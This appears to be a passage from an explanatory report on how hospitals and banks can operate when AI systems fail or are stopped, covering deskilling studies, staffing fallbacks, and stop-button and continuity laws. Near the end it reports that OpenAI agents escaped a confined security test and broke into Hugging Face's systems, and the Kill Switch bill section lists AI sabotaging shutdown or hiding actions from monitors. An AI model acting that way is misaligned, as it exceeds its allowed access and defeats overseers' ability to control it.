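| Model's advice | Doctors accepted a correction | Doctors kept a right answer against wrong advice | Accuracy the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a citation | 34% | 92% | 36% |
| With a citation | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The last column applies the same formula. Citations may not explain the whole difference, because the cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways. But a hospital that adds citations to make a model easier to check should find out whether its doctors check them.

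Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a computer could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the chatbot were faulty, since a doctor who copies good advice may write a similar note to one who reaches the same conclusion alone.

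In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a successful override of a sepsis alert. He was helping in the emergency department when the alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, the standard response. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

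This is Hart's account, and the hospital wouldn't comment on the case. The alert may have been right that the woman had sepsis, but the danger came from the treatment that followed. Hart had evidence that didn't depend on the AI, he was willing to disobey, and a doctor happened to be within earshot. A radiologist who sees only the scan and the AI's marks has less evidence to check the AI against, and so does a bank analyst who sees only a score and the data behind it.

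Too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore a correct alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to check each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

Comparable evidence from banks is harder to find. The error emails that Knight Capital's staff left unread aren't a clear example of automation bias, because nobody had designed them as alerts.

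### Do people lose the skill?

Staff who notice a fault still have to do the work unaided, and they may be out of practice. The best-known evidence of this *deskilling* comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards the centres used it only on some days, and on the days without it the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of 648 patients.

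A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but this was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have rushed more, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether the doctors were rushing or had lost skill.

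Even on days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, which also suggests that something else changed. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions were different. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the decline seems to have been in less dangerous growths.

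Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentioned seasonal variation as another possible cause and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the decline but argued that doctors with a reliable tool practise part of the task less and turn their attention to other parts. They said this is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it will need when the tool fails. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

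A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
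|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian margins of error include a small decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. But the trial wasn't randomised, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian team also used a different measure from the Polish team. It counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to smaller ones.

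The timing may matter most. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is a better guide to the first days of an outage, when staff are still used to having help, and the Norwegian result is a better guide to a long outage.

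A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors kept up their detection of adenomas when they worked without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) pointed out that the same doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it, and suggested that the software might distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these figures came from only 47 cancers. The cancers were also large enough that AI should have made little difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed to begin with.

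People who learn the job with AI may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors. Workers who can't find errors are less likely to notice when the AI makes them. But the result may depend on the job. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors.

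Scientific American's closest example to banking is a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A bank's loan officers could lose their skills in the same way if a model decided most applications for ten years, but the accounting system replaced a whole task, which is different from a model that only gives advice.

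### Are there enough people?

The ninety analysts in the earlier fraud example would have been hard to find even if all of them had kept their skills. Banks and hospitals often buy AI to save labour, which can leave them with too few staff to do the work manually.

A bank can lose the staff it would need to take over from an AI without laying anyone off. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 40 loan officers who each decide ten applications a day, or 400 in total. The bank introduces a model that decides three-quarters of the applications, so it needs only ten officers for the rest. A fifth of the officers leave each year, and the bank doesn't replace them.

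| Years after the model's introduction | Loan officers | Share of applications they could decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 26 | 65% |
| 4 | 16 | 40% |
| 6 | 10 | 25% |

The bank may never change its plan for loan officers to take over if the model fails. The plan was workable when the bank wrote it, and no single year's departures made it obviously unworkable. But if the remaining officers are out of practice and can decide only eight applications a day, they can handle only 20% of the work.

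The bank can calculate a minimum number of staff from the work that can't wait:

staff needed = urgent cases per day ÷ cases one person can handle per day

If half the applications are urgent, the bank needs 200 ÷ 8 = 25 officers. At £50,000 a year each, reducing the staff from 40 to ten saves £1.5 million a year, while keeping 25 saves £750,000, so a workable fallback costs half of what the bank hoped to save. The bank could reduce this cost by giving 15 of the 25 officers different work and calling them back in an emergency, as long as they keep in practice.

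The firms that switched to manual trading in the Flash Crash had too few traders to keep up, and hospitals may have few spare staff even before they adopt AI. According to Scientific American, members of the New York State Nurses Association told the city council in November 2025 that some large private hospital systems were spending money on AI while their units remained short of staff. The union has an interest in saying so, but a unit that is short of nurses on a normal day can't spare any to take over the work of a failed system.

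### Working on paper

Hospitals already have procedures for computer outages. When the electronic record goes down, staff typically write orders, notes and drug charts on paper forms, and send or phone test results to the wards. Many hospitals also keep a read-only copy of the record so staff can still look up allergies and recent results. Once the system is back, staff type in what they wrote on paper.

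AI complicates both the start and the end of this procedure. A read-only copy may still show the last sepsis score from before the outage, and a nurse who doesn't check the time could think it is current. When staff later enter eight hours of blood pressures, the software may record them all as taken at the time of typing. This would give a model that looks for sudden changes a misleading history, so staff need to enter the time of each measurement and treat the first alerts after a restart with caution.

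ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, included "digital darkness" among its main technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* uses the term for a sudden, widespread loss of access to electronic systems and patient information. ECRI advises hospitals to base their plans on how their staff actually work, to test whether they can restore their backups, and to decide beforehand who does what. It also recommends exercises that include long outages and partial failures.

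A plan built around loss of access doesn't cover AI that is running but wrong. The screens still work, so staff have no obvious reason to switch to paper forms. Giving up the whole electronic record because of one faulty model would also do more harm than good. The hospital needs a smaller procedure in which staff hide the model's output, tell every ward that they have done so, and check the patients whose care the model has already influenced. The University of Michigan's hospital took the first of these steps when it turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020.

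### What might help

"There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Scientific American. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest regularly working with the AI switched off and keeping separate records of how well staff do with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that AI-free work is enough. After the software arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any likely training schedule would require. Yet their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before the software arrived. If AI caused the drop, practice alone didn't prevent it. AI-free sessions might work better if doctors learned afterwards what they had missed, but that needs testing.

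AI-free sessions can also leave some patients worse off. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they switched it off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations, they might miss polyps in about eight of those 100 patients. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI, so their patients would be no worse off without it. Radiologists can avoid the problem by practising on old scans with known results, though they may concentrate harder when they know it is an exercise.

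Practicing without AI doesn't teach staff to notice when the AI is wrong. To teach this, a hospital could insert wrong AI suggestions into an exercise and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 13 of 20, they would probably miss about a third of such errors on the ward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, as a possible remedy, helping people form accurate expectations of a system, and one way to do that is to show staff the errors they missed. But the trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed bad advice, so the hospital should repeat the exercise to check whether the training worked.

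Drills of a whole department can reveal a staff shortage if managers don't bring in extra people for the day. ECRI recommends drills but gives no figures for how much they reduce harm. Drills can still measure how much work staff can do without the AI. If the ten loan officers in the example decide 80 applications in a day without the model, the bank knows that its plan covers a fifth of the work. It can then hire more people, decide which applications will wait, or stop describing its loan officers as a fallback.

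## Who may order a stop, and what must keep running?

Suppose a bank learns from a drill that its loan officers can handle only a fifth of the applications its model decides. If the model then starts to look unreliable, the bank has a strong reason to leave it running.

One kind of law requires that somebody be able to stop an AI system, and another requires a bank or hospital to keep its services running even when something breaks. Lawmakers mostly wrote the two separately, and a bank can comply with both without having planned how it will operate immediately after it switches its model off.

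### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The best-known stopping rule is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that scores people's creditworthiness or ranks emergency patients by urgency, and much of the AI in medical devices. The credit-scoring category excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so the rule generally won't cover a bank's fraud model.

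The Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state. If a hospital stops its triage software while forty patients are waiting, the software may be in a safe state, but the patients no longer have an order of priority.

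Article 15 comes closer to addressing continuity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient to faults as possible. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup plans, but the article requires neither. And the article is about keeping the AI system running, whereas a hospital that has stopped a faulty model needs a way to work without it.

The EU has delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay became law on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It was still provisional when Shelby described it.

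Under Article 26(5) of the Act, the bank or hospital that uses a system must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, and must inform the provider and the authorities. Perez considers this duty weak, because the provider writes the instructions and the hospital can't inspect the model for risks that the instructions don't mention. A regulator can have a dangerous system withdrawn or disabled, but generally only after the company responsible has failed to deal with the problem, and no public authority can press the stop button itself.

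The duty to make a system stoppable can also pass to someone who can't carry it out. If a hospital substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, the hospital legally becomes the provider. The original developer must give it reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the hospital can show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer may still be running the model on its own computers, where the hospital can't switch it off.

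### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users, and shut the model down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these, a power that the European law does not include. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

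The incidents include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill doesn't give the department direct access to anyone's servers. Disobeying would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

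The bill would cover few of the models that banks and hospitals build themselves. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A sepsis alert or a credit model costs far less to develop. The bill would affect hospitals and banks mainly through the large language models they rent. Those models can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer, as two of Anthropic's did in June.

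It says little about those customers. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary could consider both and still require nothing. The clause on emergency orders doesn't mention infrastructure. It requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary has to weigh the danger from the AI but not the danger from stopping it.

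A company that received an order would have to warn users as far as practicable, but nothing requires the warning to come before the shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before anyone had to review it, and few hospitals have a fallback that would last that long. If the company then went to court, the order could last longer.

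The bill is not law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

A printed draft of the bill is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. News reports still connect the bill to the attack because it was introduced two days after that disclosure. The bill may not cover such an attack, because it excludes incidents inside structured testing and models that the company doesn't offer to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

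### Rules that keep the service going

British financial regulators assume that systems will fail. A bank must identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set its own impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it may allow. It must then work out which people, technology and suppliers each service needs, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible emergency. Regulators have expected full compliance since 2025, and the FCA has said that the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, according to Shelby.

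DORA, the EU law under which regulators oversee critical suppliers, has also required financial firms since January 2025 to manage the risks from their information technology, test whether they can withstand disruption, report incidents, and control their dependence on suppliers. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology, so DORA covers the fraud models that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out. Those rules will not apply for more than a year.

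American hospitals have looser obligations. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires a plan for operating in an emergency, but the plan's purpose is to keep patients' electronic data secure. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also have a general emergency plan that covers which services they can still provide and how they will keep operating. A hospital could include the loss of its AI in that plan, but the Medicare rule doesn't single out AI or set a deadline for restoring services.

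British banks therefore have something close to a duty to be able to operate without their AI. If a bank's payments depend on a fraud model, the bank has to stay within its tolerance for disruption when the model stops, whether the supplier failed, a government intervened or the bank switched it off. This requirement doesn't specify when the bank should switch the model off.

### Available but wrong

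Shelby argues that the British rules also miss the most typical AI failure, in which a model degrades silently while the service stays up. Firms tend to express an impact tolerance in hours, counted from when the service goes down, so this kind of failure never counts towards it.

In an invented example, a bank handles 100,000 payments an hour and sets a tolerance of four hours. A five-hour outage delays 500,000 payments and breaches it. Suppose instead that a fault makes the fraud model block an extra 1% of honest payments, or 1,000 an hour, and nobody notices for three weeks. The bank has then blocked

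1,000 × 24 × 21 = 504,000 payments

which is slightly more than in the outage. Refusing a payment is also worse than delaying it, yet by the clock the bank was within its tolerance throughout.

The problem is more how firms use the rules than the rules themselves. British regulators require a tolerance to include a length of time but let firms add other measures, and Shelby himself describes a tolerance as a limit on the duration or extent of disruption. A bank could already decide that its payment service has failed once the model wrongly blocks more than, say, half a percent of payments. Shelby argues from reasoning and stylised examples and does not survey the tolerances that firms have set.

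He recommends a limit on wrong answers and a threshold at which the fallback takes over. The bank can measure correctness by regularly running cases with known answers through the model. This is harder with a rented model, which may change without notice.

The threshold is useful only if there is a fallback. Shelby sorts AI systems by how easily a firm could do without them. A complete ranking would also account for *criticality*, meaning how badly a system's failure would damage an important service.

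| Tier | Criticality | Could the firm do without the AI? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan for the loss of the supplier and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Yes, with another model, fixed rules or staff | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | No | Watch for important services that start to depend on it |
| 4 | Low | Yes, with another model | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

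Cutting staff can move a system towards Tier 1, as deleting old rules can. Shelby gives the example of a bank's AI assistant that is in Tier 2 because the call centre could take over from it. If the bank then shrinks the call centre, the register may still list the call centre as the fallback. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional", and the bank with ten loan officers left has one too.

Shelby acknowledges that the ranking is a matter of judgement. Two managers could disagree about whether a service has a fallback if staff can run it manually for six hours. Shelby suggests developing a score for the time and effort needed to replace each model, which would make the tiers easier to compare.

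He also thinks firms divide the work badly. A model-risk committee checks whether an AI system is accurate and fair, and a separate resilience team plans for outages, but the two rarely share a list of systems. The committee may therefore know that a model is drifting without knowing which service would fail, and the resilience team, which knows the service, may not know about the model.

### India's draft asks for both

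The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft, which covers banks, other lenders and credit bureaus, includes both duties. Under paragraph 43, business continuity plans should cover models, including what happens if a model is unavailable, fails or performs worse. The fallback can be manual work, a substitute or a backup. Under paragraph 60, firms should have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including kill switches.

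Paragraph 43 lists degraded performance as well as unavailability, so it covers the failure that Shelby thinks tolerances miss. Under the draft, firms should also take account of automation bias and fatigue, make sure the staff who oversee a model know enough to challenge it, and review overrides and near misses. Customers dealing with an AI system should be able to ask for a person.

However, the two paragraphs don't refer to each other. The draft doesn't require the fallback to be ready before anyone uses the kill switch, or specify how long it should last or how much of the service it should maintain. It also has no provision for firms to rehearse the fallback. A bank could install a kill switch, write "manual processing" in its continuity plan, and appear to comply with both paragraphs even if it had nobody to do the processing.

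The text is also guidance on what firms "should" do, and the central bank's binding directions prevail if the two conflict. The June version was a draft, to be finalized after public consultation.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near harm involving AI, to try to measure the problem. He examined 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental. In 80% of the remaining 1,213, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm.

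| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Built-in cutoffs were the rarest kind of stop. Perez judged that somebody could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but he judged that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For agents and other systems that act on their own, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

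The 80% doesn't measure how often banks and hospitals fail to stop a faulty model. Most entries in the database concern other problems, such as deepfakes, misinformation and biased classification. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it misses many successful stops. Suppose 1,000 hospital systems develop faults, and staff switch off 900 of them before anyone is harmed, without publicity. Staff stop another 20 only after harm has begun, and never stop the last 80. In a database of the 100 harmful cases, 80% would be unstopped, compared with 8% of all the faulty systems. The real database does accept near misses, but a hospital has little reason to announce one.

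Some of the incidents were also over almost at once. Perez counts a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, as an incident with no stop. He also doesn't count it as a stop when a company withdraws a product after the harm is complete. This is reasonable for his question, but it means "no stop" covers both systems that kept running for years and accidents that took seconds.

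Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the incidents instead of reading and classifying every report himself. Each model coded all the incidents without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Since most incidents had no stop, two coders would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed five.

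The main finding is fairly reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. The finding about legal authority is less reliable, because Perez instructed the models to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited that instruction in 331 of the 506 cases, so the result partly reflects a choice Perez made before the counting began. Perez acknowledges this and adds that some readers would class many of those cases as technical.

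### Seven instruments out of forty

In the same article, Perez looked for duties to stop in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding one: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, one law from Vietnam and one from California. Just three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system that is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or a customer's right to use it.

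Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns the duties most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension. Systems already running in health care and finance have 18 months to comply, longer than most other systems get, but the authorities can suspend them sooner if they threaten serious harm. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent danger to life. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many officials hold the power and none has an organisation set up to use it.

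The count understates how much law applies to banks, because Perez left out rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as the EU's kill-switch rule for trading firms. But none of the forty instruments in the survey specifies the order in which to shut a system down, and almost none specifies what to preserve.

### Stopping what nobody has reported

People who have the power to stop a system can't use it in time if they don't know that the system has gone wrong. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, which should have been confined to a cyber-security test, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents they were, but it could only shut them out of its own computers. OpenAI could have shut down the agents, but during the attack it didn't know what they were doing. It traced the attack to its own test four days later,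 Perez reports.

A hospital would be in Hugging Face's position if another company's agent got into its patient portal. The hospital could block the agent if it noticed the intrusion, but the agent could move on to other hospitals until somebody alerted its operator.

Reporting deadlines are long by comparison. The AI Act gives a provider up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread. The American bill would also allow 15 days, during which the fraud model in the earlier example would score 36 million payments.

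The reports also don't go to everyone who needs them. A European hospital that finds a serious fault must tell the provider first and then the authorities. None of the European, Californian or New York rules provides for publishing individual reports, so a second hospital with the same model may hear nothing. Perez proposes that hospitals and banks report to the provider and the authorities at the same time, and that the authorities be required to decide by a deadline whether to act on credible evidence from them. That would speed up an official stop, but a direct warning to the model's other users would be quicker still, since each could suspend its own use without waiting for a decision.

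### A duty to keep serving people

Perez would connect the two kinds of law with a new duty, which hospitals, banks and utilities would owe to the people they serve. They would have to provide essential services during any interruption to AI, but only at a minimum level, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. Rules for each sector would set that level. The regulator would also need a plan for working without the systems it might order stopped.

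He says that existing continuity law imposes no such duty, but he cites only American rules, which cover health data, the electricity grid and bank examinations. His claim is too broad, because British banks must already keep disruption to important services within set limits. For them, the duty would add little except an explicit mention of AI. It would change more for American hospitals, whose emergency plans don't have to show that the hospital can treat patients without AI.

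The most obvious objection is cost. In the earlier example, a bank that kept enough loan officers for its urgent cases gave up half of what it had hoped to save. A small hospital might decide it couldn't afford both the AI and the staff to replace it, and its patients would lose whatever benefit the AI offered. The duty would cost less if it applied only to systems in Shelby's first two tiers, since a tool that drafts newsletters, for example, doesn't need a standby team.

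Another objection is that regulators will sometimes stop a system that works. Perez accepts this risk and suggests limits on emergency orders. Each order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire soon unless the authority shows again that the order is needed. Those affected should get a prompt review. The American bill provides a review but no expiry date or conditions for a restart.

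A working fallback also changes when a stop is worthwhile. Suppose that leaving a faulty model running would cost *H*, stopping it would cost *S*, and a stop would prevent all the harm. If the chance that the model is faulty is *p*, the regulator should stop it when

p > S ÷ H

If *H* is £40 million and a stop costs £10 million because the bank has no fallback, the regulator should order a stop only if it is more than 25% sure of the fault. If a rehearsed fallback cuts the cost of a stop to £2 million, the threshold falls to 5%. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues that in much larger emergencies, where governments might have to cut off data centres or electricity, officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that society can cope with the damage.

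Better fallbacks would therefore probably lead to more wrongful stops, though each would do less harm. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance that their model is faulty. If all ten have fallbacks, stopping every model would cost £20 million, and leaving them running would cost £40 million on average. The regulator is right to stop them, even though about nine of the ten models will turn out to be sound. The banks with sound models would each lose £2 million unnecessarily and may disagree with the decision, and the formula doesn't cover who should compensate them.

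Perez also wants the law to require a delay before some actions become irreversible, to reduce the damage when a stop comes too late. For example, a bank might have to hold certain transfers before they settle, so that it could recall the last hour's payments after discovering a fault. He would limit the delay to actions whose possible harm justifies it, perhaps an hour for a house purchase, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as with an insulin dose.
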